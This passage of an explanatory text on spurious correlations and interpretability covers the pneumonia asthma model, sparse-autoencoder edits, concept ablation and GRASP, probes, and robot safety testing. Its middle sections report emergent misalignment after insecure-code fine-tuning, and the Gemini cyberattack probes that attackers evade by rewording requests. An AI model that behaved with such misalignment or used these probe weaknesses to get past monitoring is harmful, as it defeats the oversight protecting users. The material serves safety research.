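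An expert can edit the same graphs without retraining the model, either setting the asthma score to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not push predictions up or down overall. A neural network has no separate part for each factor that an expert could remove in this way.

This openness cost little or no accuracy. Caruana and colleagues also tried the models on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

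| AUC | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

Random forests and LogitBoost combine many small models and are hard to read. The comparison omits the original neural network, which Caruana and colleagues say beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia records. It may therefore still have been slightly better than the GA2M.

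### What else the curves revealed

The asthma effect appeared again in the GA2M, along with two similar effects that the 1990s researchers had not recognised. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care.

The graph for heart rate showed that the database used zero for both normal and missing results. For 91% of patients the recorded heart rate was 0, and nobody had a value between 40 and 120. No model could therefore distinguish a patient with a healthy pulse from one whose pulse nobody had recorded. The database coded a kidney function test the same way, and a zero there lowered the predicted risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for patients who look well. If a hospital stopped ordering the test to save money, very sick patients would also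 be recorded as zero, which would lower their predicted risk.

Other oddities in the model have no agreed explanation. Its predicted risk jumped at ages 67 and 86 and fell after 100. The first jump might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, and the fall might have occurred because the data included very few patients that old.

Reading every curve is practical when a model has 56 terms. For the hospital readmission model, which had more than 4,000, Caruana and colleagues instead examined the predictions for three patients, looking at the six terms that raised each patient's risk the most. This can explain why a patient's score is high, but it is a poor way to find a term like asthma, which is harmful because it makes the score too low.

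### The limits of deleting a term

Readers caught the asthma rule because they already knew it was wrong. They are less likely to question a false pattern that fits their expectations, and they may delete a true one that surprises them. Even experts can misread a curve. In *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), researchers examined an explainable boosting machine, a model of the same additive kind, that detects the tops of violent storms in satellite images. They first blamed shadows for a suspicious spike in the score for dark areas, but a closer look at the images showed this was wrong.

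Related findings can also carry the signal an editor meant to remove. The pneumonia records list wheezing and chronic lung disease separately from asthma. They also count how many of ten diseases each patient has, and asthma is one of the ten. Suppose a patient has all three conditions, and the model subtracts 0.4 for asthma, 0.2 for chronic lung disease and 0.1 for wheezing. Deleting the asthma term still leaves a reduction of 0.3, which lowers the odds of death by about a quarter. Removing asthma from the data and retraining could be worse, because the other terms may then absorb part of its effect. Caruana and colleagues warn that the model's curves change in this way when someone adds or removes a correlated finding.

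*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that addresses part of this problem. When someone selects part of a curve, it lists the other findings that are unusually common or rare among the affected patients, and it recalculates the model's accuracy after each edit. The team worked with a physician to edit the pneumonia model. They set the asthma effect to zero, smoothed the jump in risk for patients in their late eighties, and raised the risk for people over 100 to match that of slightly younger patients. The change for people over 100 affected 28 patients in the sample, disproportionately women, and lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004.

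That accuracy figure can't show whether an edit was right, because it comes from patients who all had the usual hospital treatment. The asthma rule improves predictions on those records. Editors therefore have to use their own judgement, and they don't always agree. When Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists a loan model that rated people with almost no debt as worse risks, five thought the pattern made sense, but two of those five still removed it.

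*Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) edits a model that predicts how far the ground slides sideways in an earthquake, changing the curves only for features whose physics is known. Nobody knows as much about how each of 46 findings affects a pneumonia patient who stays at home.

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, credit the readable model with exposing the problem but raise a more basic objection, that changing the asthma weight was the wrong response because the model still predicted risk for hospital patients. This seems right. With the asthma term at zero, the model gives an asthma patient the risk of an average patient in hospital, and all its other terms still describe hospital care.

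### Predicting the outcome of each decision

The alternative is to predict what will happen under each option. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes models that give two risks for the same person, one if the decision-maker intervenes and one if not. For the hypothetical asthma patients, the risk would be 5% with admission and 25% without it, so a doctor could see how much admission would help.

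Such models need data on both options. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that if the pneumonia records had included the intensity of treatment, a retrained model would probably have shown that asthma raises the risk. Those records would distinguish intensive care from care on an ordinary ward, but they still would not cover patients at home.

The Pittsburgh researchers later obtained data on such patients. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used records of 2,287 people treated in hospital or at home. It counted not only deaths but also severe complications and admissions to intensive care for emergencies such as respiratory failure. Rating a patient low-risk was therefore no longer counted as correct if intensive care had rescued that patient from respiratory failure. Of the 11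 models compared, a neural network predicted best.

Jones, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Validating hospital admission criteria for decision support in pneumonia*, checked a set of admission criteria against what happened to patients whom Utah emergency departments had sent home. They counted a failure if the patient entered hospital within 7 days or died within 30. This evidence is much closer to what the decision requires, but doctors had chosen who went home, and probably chose people who looked well for reasons that were not recorded. If so, another patient with the same recorded findings may be in more danger at home than those outcomes suggest.

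Newer methods can also estimate the effect of a partial change in policy. *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* (2025) gives a method for estimating, for example, what would happen to people with given characteristics if only 10% of the population could get a treatment, and applies it to text-message reminders. The largest recent test is *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), which used the records of 4 million people in the UK to predict risk under preventive treatments. Its best model's predictions differed from observed risks by about 0.1 percentage points on average. But observed risks come from the care people actually received, so the accuracy of predictions for other treatments depends on whether the researchers' assumptions about cause and effect are right.

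Most medical models do not attempt this. According to *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026), much of the clinical AI in use that tracks patients over time still forecasts what will happen under existing care. Those forecasts can be very useful for planning beds and staff. But a hospital that starts using one to decide who gets a bed is treating it as a forecast of what would happen without the bed, as the pneumonia project did. Its model may also have no visible rule, like the one about asthma, to reveal the error.

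## Finding and removing merged concepts inside a network

A neural network spreads what it has learned across thousands of numbers, most of which serve several purposes at once, so it has no asthma term to delete, unlike the readable pneumonia model. Researchers have built tools that try to break a network's representations into parts that people can read and remove one at a time. One widely copied test of these tools used a classifier that had merged profession with gender.

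### Professors and nurses

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on the representations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender perfectly predicted profession.

The researchers then tested it on equal numbers of biographies of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Its answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time. These figures imply that its answers followed gender in about three quarters of the biographies where the two conflicted.

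To see what the classifier relied on, Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a representation as a sum:

representation = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + … + constant + error

Each v, called a feature, is a fixed direction in the space of representations, and each a measures how active that feature is on the current input. These autoencoders had 64 times as many features as the representation had numbers, but training penalised activity, so only a few features were active at once. Ideally, each feature responds to one thing that a person can recognise, such as feminine pronouns.

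The researchers' method, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's accuracy on the biased biographies, and keep the most influential ones. There were 67.
2. Read the texts that activate each of these features most, and judge whether the feature should matter for profession. The researchers decided that 55 should not.
3. Set those 55 features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
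4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies with the features still removed.

| | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
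| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A perfect classifier's predictions would match gender 50% of the time. The edited and retrained classifier came close to that, and it was as accurate on average as one trained on balanced data, although it had never seen a male nurse or a female professor in training. Most ways of correcting a proxy need examples that separate it from the real target, like the CoinRun levels with a moved coin. This method used people's judgements about the features instead. Removing individual neurons, the network's basic units, worked much worse, even when balanced data was used to choose which ones to remove. The researchers could make almost no sense of the neurons by inspecting them.

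Marks and colleagues argue that the person reading the features doesn't need to know the shortcut in advance. That is true in principle, but they planted the shortcut in this case themselves, and it was gender, which is easy to recognise. The method also only removes features, so it can stop a network from using a proxy but can't separate two kinds of thing that have the same representation.

### The same edit in larger models

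Yin, Wei and colleagues repeated the test in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), using two versions of Google's Gemma 2 with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Removing the features again brought the gender figure close to 50%, but accuracy on profession rose only from 69.6% to 72.8% in the smaller model and from 70.8% to 77.1% in the larger one. Retraining then raised accuracy on profession to 94.2% and 96.0%. Retraining was essential here, though it had been optional for Pythia, perhaps because the removed features also carried information about profession.

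The advantage of SHIFT with retraining over a simpler method, concept bottleneck probing, also shrank. The simpler method needs no sparse autoencoder, and its classifier uses only scores for how closely a text matches a list of named concepts. SHIFT with retraining beat concept bottleneck probing by 9.8 percentage points on Pythia, 4.1 on the smaller Gemma and 1.3 on the larger.

### Blocking a concept during training

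Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to prevent a model from learning the wrong thing, whereas SHIFT repairs a classifier that already has. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, and it can teach the model more than the developer intended. When Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment.

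Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain the broader misalignment as a conflation in the data. Every example combined the task of writing vulnerable code with the manner of someone hiding malicious intent, so the model learned both. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as teaching material, the broader misalignment did not appear.

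Concept ablation fine-tuning starts by finding directions in the model's representations that stand for the unwanted concept. Researchers can take candidates from a sparse autoencoder or from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which representations vary most. A person then decides which candidates are unwanted. During fine-tuning, the program removes the part of each representation h that lies along an unwanted direction v, where v has length 1:

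h′ = h − (h · v)v

If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). The later layers can't use the second number to improve the model's answers, so training is less likely to make the model depend on it. After training, the developer uses the model without the removal.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compared results for a coding model with 32 billion parameters. Success on the task means writing insecure code, which the model was fine-tuned to do and did 39.9% of the time before fine-tuning. The misalignment figures exclude incoherent answers.

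| | Misaligned answers to general questions | Success at the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' own method | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Concept ablation reduced misalignment, but the sparse autoencoder version left more than half of it, and both versions made the model worse at its task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute this kind of loss to removing the whole direction, including any information along it that the task needs. The method has also had limited testing. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) says it reduced emergent misalignment roughly tenfold on two models, but that the sparse autoencoder version requires training new autoencoders for every model and having people interpret their features.

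Casademunt and colleagues have also used the method against gender bias. Mu and Chen (2026) adapted it to hospital discharge notes in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*. Their model predicts which patients will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. It could learn to rely on templates, separators and standard phrases, which reflect how a hospital writes its notes. While training the predictor, the researchers removed the features that a language model had labelled as formatting. This improved on ordinary fine-tuning of the same models. But the test notes came from the same hospital database as the training notes, so the result doesn't show that the predictor would work better in another hospital.

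### Finding the direction without labels

All these methods require a person or a language model to recognise the unwanted concept. GRASP looks for it in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It assumes that the unwanted concept pushes the weights the same way in every example, while a varied task pushes them in many ways. If so, the strongest single pattern in the weight changes should be the unwanted concept.

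The developer fine-tunes the model once, extracts that pattern from each part of the network, and discards the fine-tuned model. The developer then fine-tunes the original model again, removing the pattern from every update. This leaves the representations intact, so the model can still use information already encoded along that direction. None of the resulting model's 800 answers to general questions was misaligned.

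GRASP also helped when Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a model on financial advice from Reddit that they had selected to lean politically right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473. With GRASP, it rose to 0.397, less than half as much.

The researchers chose datasets that seemed to meet their assumptions. If a task is narrow and repetitive, the strongest pattern may be the task itself, and blocking it would stop the model from learning what the developer wants. The researchers recommend inspecting the pattern before removing it, which requires some of the human judgement that the method was meant to avoid.

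Blocking a direction can also become less effective as training continues. In one comparison, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues blocked a direction they had found using labelled answers. Misalignment was 0.6% after one pass through the training data and 3.3% after two. They attribute the increase to the model encoding the same persona along new directions.

Other defences have drawbacks too. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested one that adds an "evil" direction during training, so that fitting the data does not require the weights to shift that way. It worked well in ordinary fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning it could stop a model from learning its task at all. The best method overall mixed in ordinary examples of good behaviour, chosen because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than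 an aligned model did.

Editing one concept can also disturb another. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) cites several studies in which changing a model along a direction chosen for one behaviour weakened its refusals of harmful requests. A developer who removes a concept therefore has to test other behaviours as well as the one that prompted the edit.

### A probe can find a distinction the network doesn't use

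Before removing or restoring a distinction, a developer needs to know whether the network has it and whether the network uses it. A linear probe can establish only whether the network has it, as with the airplanes and dogs in the network trained on five labels.

Suppose the warehouse robot's representation has two numbers, one for signs of life and one for how easily an obstacle moves, and the robot computes:

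push score = 0 × signs of life + 1 × ease of moving

A probe that reads the first number will identify people perfectly, but the robot will still push them because its own calculation gives that number a weight of zero.

A causal test, like the swapping of channels in the maze network, would reveal this. Marks and colleagues illustrate such a test with grammar. After "The teacher", a language model should prefer "is", and after "The teachers", it should prefer "are". Let m be the logarithm of the probability of "are" minus the logarithm of the probability of "is". The researchers run the model on both phrases, then run it again on "The teacher" with one internal part set to the value it had for "The teachers":

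effect of the part = m after the swap − m before the swap

Suppose m is −3 for "The teacher". If swapping one feature raises m to −1, that feature has an effect of 2 and helps determine the verb. If swapping another feature leaves m at −3, the model does not depend on that feature for this choice, even if a probe can detect "plural" from it perfectly. On several similar grammar tasks, fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half.

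Statistical association can point to the wrong feature. In an example from *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), removing the feature with the highest association score barely changed a language model's probability for the word "Turkish". Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403, although that edit was a quarter as large as the first.

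The general reason, according to the same paper, is that two networks can behave identically on every observed input and still respond differently to a change those inputs never contained. Correlations and probe weights come only from the observed inputs, so they can't determine how a network would respond to such a change. In the biased biographies, for instance, gender never varied separately from profession.

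Causal tests can also mislead. If a network keeps a distinction in two places, removing it from one may have no effect because the other still works. Testing several parts together helps with this. Setting a feature to zero may also produce a representation that no real input would, and the network's reaction may then mean little. Swapping in a value from a real input, as in the grammar test, reduces this problem.

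### A sparse autoencoder can also be too coarse

A sparse autoencoder has its own categories, which may not match the ones a developer cares about. For example, a single feature might respond to both people and mannequins. Someone who labeled that feature "person" would think the network couldn't tell the two apart, even though it was the autoencoder that had merged them.

Two other faults make it easy to remove only part of a concept. In feature splitting, several narrower features each cover part of one concept. A small autoencoder might have one feature for nurses, while a larger one has separate features for hospital nurses, school nurses and midwives. In feature absorption, a narrow feature takes over some of a general feature's cases. A feature for women's names might be active on every name except Mary, because Mary has its own feature. Removing only the general feature would leave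 Mary as a clue to gender.

Rare distinctions are especially easy to miss. Sparse autoencoders learn to reconstruct typical representations with few active features, so a concept that appears once in a million inputs hardly affects their training score. Rare people had little effect on the robot's training for the same reason. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that autoencoders specialised for one subject captured rare concepts that general ones missed, and that using them improved the edit of the profession classifier.

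Adding features to an autoencoder does not reliably separate merged concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested autoencoders on vision models by changing one attribute of an image at a time and checking whether the matching features responded. Larger autoencoders could do worse, and medium-sized ones offered the best compromise. Some information also ends up in the error term, which no feature describes. In Marks and colleagues' autoencoders, the error term accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the representations.

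Google DeepMind's interpretability team became more pessimistic about sparse autoencoders in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to use them to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which also need much less compute. Partly for this reason, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

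Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion about finding shortcuts. The autoencoders looked promising at first, but simpler methods gave similar results. They also point out that the main successes, including the profession experiment, each rest on one example studied in detail. That experiment has since become a standard benchmark (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026), so many later tests measure performance on much the same problem.

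Even so, a probe can't fully replace a sparse autoencoder, because training a probe requires someone to name a distinction and collect labelled examples of it. A sparse autoencoder needs neither to produce a list of features, and a reader may notice something unexpected in that list. It is reasonable to use the autoencoder to suggest possible shortcuts, then check them with probes and causal tests.

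### Probes on unfamiliar inputs

A probe can itself learn a proxy from its training data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) found that probes usually beat autoencoder features on data like the probes' training data, but that the performance of both varied widely on other data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes a "refusal" feature that researchers identified in chat conversations but that failed on ordinary web text. An auditor who checks a distinction only on the old inputs may therefore be wrong about the new ones.

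Google DeepMind met this problem when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short requests failed on long ones. One cause is averaging. A common kind of probe scores each token, which is a word or part of a word, and takes the mean. Suppose ten tokens about an attack score 5 each and every other token scores −1:

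| | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Request of 20 tokens | 2 | 5 |
| Request of 1,000 tokens | −0.94 | 5 |

With a threshold of zero, the mean catches the attack in the short request but misses it in the long one. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that use the highest-scoring token, or the highest average over a short run of tokens, so that harmless text elsewhere can't dilute the signal. These probes did better on long requests without being trained on them, which would have taken more computation. The new designs alone didn't handle every kind of unfamiliar input, so the researchers also had to train the probes on more varied data.

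The best system used a probe to decide the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the margin of uncertainty was wide. Google has put probes based on this work into its public Gemini products. The probes remain vulnerable to attackers who keep changing a request until it gets through.

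### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Developers can use a probe only to test for a problem they already suspect, and many would rather have a tool that reveals problems they don't suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested three kinds of explanation for this purpose. The first marks the parts of an input that most affected the answer, the second measures the influence of concepts that people have named, and the third lists the most relevant training examples.

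The researchers added artificial signals to training images and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. They then tested whether explanation methods would reveal a signal to someone who didn't know about it. The methods were ineffective, particularly when the signal had no clear outline, such as a blurred background. Explanations that mark parts of an input also suggested shortcuts in models that had none.

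*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations of models with a shortcut to explanations of models without one. That is a fair way to rate the methods, but a developer worried about a model rarely has a copy without the shortcut.

Developers can still check their tools on models whose faults they know. *Pando* (2026) provides 720 language models, each fine-tuned to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information according to a known rule. Some give the true reason for their decisions, some give a false one and some give none. If a tool can't recover the rule from these models, its failure to find a fault in another model is weak evidence that the model has none.

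### Reading shortcuts from the weights

A shortcut that holds in every available example causes no errors, so reviewing errors can't reveal it. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) presents BEE, a method that looks for traces of such shortcuts in the weights. BEE uses a model such as CLIP, which represents pictures and phrases in the same space, so the phrase "fire truck" lies near pictures of fire trucks.

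BEE trains a simple classifier on these representations. The weights for each class start as the representation of the class's name, then drift during training towards whatever helps to predict the class. If firefighters appear in many pictures of fire trucks, the weights for "fire truck" move towards "firefighter". BEE collects possible concepts from automatic captions of the training pictures, discards those that belong to the meaning of a class, and scores the rest:

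score of concept c for class k = (w_k · c) − (lowest value of w_j · c for any class j)

Here w_k is the trained weights for class k, and c is the representation of the concept. If "firemen" has a similarity of 0.30 to fire truck and 0.05 to the least similar class, its score is 0.25. A high score means the concept counts much more towards that class than towards the least similar one.

Păduraru and colleagues applied BEE to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. To check one of BEE's warnings, they generated 1,000 pictures of peafowl alone and 1,000 of peafowl with firefighters. The classifier recognised the bird in all of the first set and in 5.3% of the second. It labelled 93.4% of the second set "fire truck", although none of the pictures contained one. Other networks trained on ImageNet made similar mistakes at very different rates. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 100%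 to 30.1%, while the accuracy of Swin-B, a newer network, fell to 81.5%.

BEE also found a shortcut in a classifier of notes about chest X-rays. The classifier used the phrase "chest examination" as evidence that nothing was wrong, because notes about healthy patients often mention the examination itself. It labelled a sentence as healthy even though the sentence stated that the chest examination had found signs of disease.

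The list of shortcuts can also guide training. In one test, every waterbird in the training pictures was over water and every landbird was over land. Ordinary training gave 43.2% accuracy on the group of test pictures where the classifier did worst. Adding a penalty for linking BEE's concepts to particular classes raised this to 57.9%, compared with 46.6% for a penalty based on randomly chosen concepts. The gain was similar for abusive online comments, from 18.6% to 31.3%, but accuracy for celebrities' hair colour hardly changed, from 9.6% to 10.4%.

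BEE can only find shortcuts named in its list of concepts. Captions seldom mention a blurred background, so BEE might miss the kind of signal that the explanation methods failed to detect. Its filter could also discard a chest drain as part of the meaning of "collapsed lung". Because BEE looks only for proxies, it would miss a merger like the warehouse robot's obstacle category.

### Measuring entanglement

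Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes a way to judge whether a known shortcut is harmful. Singh trained two small language models to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. In the most biased training set, 99% of the reviews had a planted cue, with negative reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case. One of the models, Llama 3.2 1B, was 49.0% accurate on reviews without the cue after training on this set, compared with 93.2% after training on unbiased data.

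During training, Singh fitted one probe for the review's sentiment and another for the cue, then compared their directions:

entanglement = |cos(w_task, w_shortcut)|

Entanglement is 0 if the directions are at right angles and 1 if they lie along the same line. It was high in the later layers when the models relied on capitals. Penalizing entanglement during training improved accuracy on unbiased data, both for capitals and for a second task in which the shortcut was the number of words two sentences shared. The gain was exactly 10.0 percentage points in all four comparisons (two models on each of two tasks). That would be a remarkable coincidence, so the result needs independent replication.

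A third cue shows the limits of the measure. Singh put "Speaker 1:" before positive reviews and "Speaker 2:" before negative ones. Probes could detect this cue almost perfectly, but entanglement was below 0.01 in both models, and the penalty did not help. Singh takes this as evidence that a shortcut can be present in a representation without doing much harm. But the two models were 14.0 and 11.5 percentage points less accurate on reviews without the cue.

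A network can use two directions that are at right angles. Suppose a model adds the two signals:

score = sentiment + 2 × speaker

The entanglement is zero, but a positive review with a sentiment of 1 and a speaker signal of −1 gets a score of −1, so the model classifies it as negative. Low entanglement therefore doesn't mean that a shortcut is harmless. Changing "Speaker 1:" to "Speaker 2:" in front of the same review and counting how often the answer changes would directly measure how much the models rely on the cue.

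## A check before the scope is widened

Changing "Speaker 1:" to "Speaker 2:" and counting the changed answers works only if someone already suspects that cue. A developer who is about to widen a system's scope has an advantage here, because the planned change gives clues about which differences will start to matter. The following check starts from those clues:

1. Record the new inputs, actions and uses.
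2. For each new action or use, list pairs of situations that now need different treatment.
3. Build contrast sets, which are test cases that separate properties that usually occur together.
4. Test the system's behaviour on each pair.
5. Probe its representations for the distinction.
6. Test whether the distinction drives its behaviour.
7. Retrain the system, add an input, restrict its scope or monitor it, depending on where it loses the distinction.

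These methods all exist already, but the combination is not an established standard, and nobody has tested whether it catches more faults than ordinary testing. The following example uses the warehouse robot, with invented results.

### Steps 1 and 2: from the change to a list of pairs

Suppose the firm moves the robot to a building with fewer people, fits the arm and lets the fire officer use the obstacle log. The record of the change would look like this:

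| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1 obstacle in 100 is a person | 1 obstacle in 2,000 is a person, and there are stepladders |
| Actions | Halt | Halt or push aside |
| Uses of the output | Moving boxes | Moving boxes and finding people in a fire |

The record should describe what the system can do, which may be more than anyone planned. Anthropic's security exercises were connected to the internet by mistake, and a test connection from inside one would have revealed this. The record should also include new versions of components, since Waymo's school-bus fault appeared when an old rule received new predictions.

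Engineers then list the kinds of thing that the software puts in the category "obstacle" and write down the best action for each. Two kinds form a pair to test if their best actions differ. With 20 kinds of obstacle there are 190 possible pairs, but if the robot should halt for 4 kinds and push the other 16, only 4 × 16 = 64 pairs matter. The engineers can start with the pairs where a mistake does most harm and where the two things look most alike, because networks trained on coarse labels often lose the differences between similar things. These pairs would come near the top:

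| Halt | Push aside |
|---|---|
| A person standing still | A mannequin |
| A stepladder with someone at the top | An empty stepladder |
| A mannequin with a worker crouching behind it | A mannequin with nothing behind it |

The fire officer's use adds another pair, an aisle with a person in it and an aisle with only mannequins. The robot drives the same way in both, so a list based only on its actions would leave this pair out.

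### Steps 3 and 4: contrast sets and trials

People in the warehouse usually move and mannequins usually stand still. A robot that goes by movement would therefore get nearly every ordinary case right. A contrast set supplies the unusual combinations:

| | Moving | Standing still |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Ordinary case | Contrast case |
| Mannequin | Contrast case | Ordinary case |

The testers could wheel mannequins past the robot on a trolley and ask volunteers to stand still beside a clothes rail. If the robot stops for the trolley but pushes the volunteers, it is using movement to judge what is alive. The testers can disconnect the arm and record what the robot would have done, so nobody has to be in danger. In 2020, Matt Gardner and colleagues introduced the term "contrast set" for tests of language models in which experts made small changes to test examples, usually changing the right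 answer.

Random trials would show almost nothing about how the robot treats people. If 1 obstacle in 2,000 is a person, 3,000 random trials contain 1.5 people on average and have a 22% chance of containing none. A robot that pushed every person it met could still choose correctly about 99.95% of the time. The testers therefore have to seek out trials that involve people.

Suppose they run 3,000 trials with people and the robot never pushes one. Its failure rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

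(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 trials, the bound is 0.1%. Meeting that many people through random trials would take about 6 million obstacles.

Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on how many people the robot meets. If it encounters 10,000 obstacles a day, about 5 of them are people, and at a failure rate of 0.1% it would push someone every 200 days on average. To show with the same confidence that it would push someone less than once in ten years on average, the firm would need about 55,000 trials without a failure.

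The bound also holds only for people like those in the trials. Tests on adults standing in good light don't show what the robot would do to a child, or to someone who has collapsed on the floor. The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If 30 volunteers each take part 100 times, and the robot's mistakes depend mainly on who is in front of it, the effective sample size is closer to 30 than to 3,000, and the bound is about 10%.

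### Choosing the test split from the intended use

Developers usually split their data into one part for training and another for testing, and they have to decide whether the same person may appear in both. Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, argues that the answer should depend on how the system will be used. If it will deal with new people, the test should contain only people absent from its training data. If it will make predictions about people it already has data on, they may appear in both parts, but the training may use only information that would be available before each prediction. A system used in a warehouse that admits visitors should therefore be tested only on people it was not trained on.

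Hendel shows how much the choice can matter with models that predict whether intensive-care patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, within 12 hours. Patients' records have gaps, and developers often fill each gap with the patient's last measured value. This table gives the models' AUC:

| | Gaps left | Gaps filled | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours from the same patients in training and test | 0.724 | 0.887 | 0.163 |
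| Test patients absent from training | 0.694 | 0.740 | 0.046 |

A hospital that wants to use the model on new patients, but tests it the first way, would estimate the benefit of filling the gaps at more than three times its real size. Filled-in values repeat from hour to hour, which makes it easy for the model to score well partly by matching test records to patients whose outcomes were in its training data.

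However, a dataset can make patients recognisable without inflating a model's score. With the gaps filled, a classifier could tell whether two records came from the same patient with an AUC of 0.993. But adding the test patients' earlier hours to the training data gave no advantage when it was limited to hours whose outcomes were already known by the time of testing. None of those hours was followed by sepsis within 12 hours, so recognising a patient may have been of little help. Records of students' clicks on a learning site also identified the student better than chance, with an AUC of 0.660, but this had no clear effect on predictions. Hendel concludes that developers can use recoverable information to decide what to check, but can learn whether it matters only by comparing results. The robot therefore needs a causal test as well as a probe.

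Hendel also compared the sepsis models with one that received no clinical values, only the hour of the patient's stay and how often staff had taken each measurement. This model reached an AUC of 0.761 on new patients, and adding the clinical values raised the AUC by 0.018. A model that appears to assess a patient's condition may therefore be relying mostly on what the staff are doing, and could fail in a hospital with different routines. The sepsis results come from one collection of records and one prediction window, so the size of these effects may differ elsewhere.

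### Steps 5 to 7: finding the fault and choosing a repair

Suppose instead that the robot fails its trials, and would have pushed 40 of 100 motionless people. The firm knows that the arm is unsafe, but not which repair to make. To narrow this down, the engineers can train a new classifier on the camera images and see whether the images contain enough information to separate people from mannequins. They can train probes to look for the same information in the network's representations at several layers. They can also replace the part of a person's representation that a probe reads with the same part of a mannequin's, and see whether the robot's score for pushing changes.

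| New classifier | Probes | Effect of the swap | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fail | Not tested | The images lack the distinction | Add a heat sensor |
| Succeeds | Fail | Not tested | The representation lacks it | Retrain the network on labelled people and mannequins |
| Succeeds | Succeed | None | The network doesn't use it | Retrain the last stage |
| Succeeds | Succeed | The score rises, but the robot was already pushing | Other cues outweigh it | Train on more contrast cases |

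The probes need contrast cases too, or they may learn to detect movement instead of people. Each row of the table gives a likely fault, which the engineers should confirm. For instance, the new classifier may have had too few examples, or the swap may have missed a second copy of the distinction.

If the new classifier is 99% accurate, the best probe is 97% accurate and the swap has no effect, the engineers should first try retraining the last stage. They then have to repeat the trials with new volunteers, because the robot will have trained on data from the old ones.

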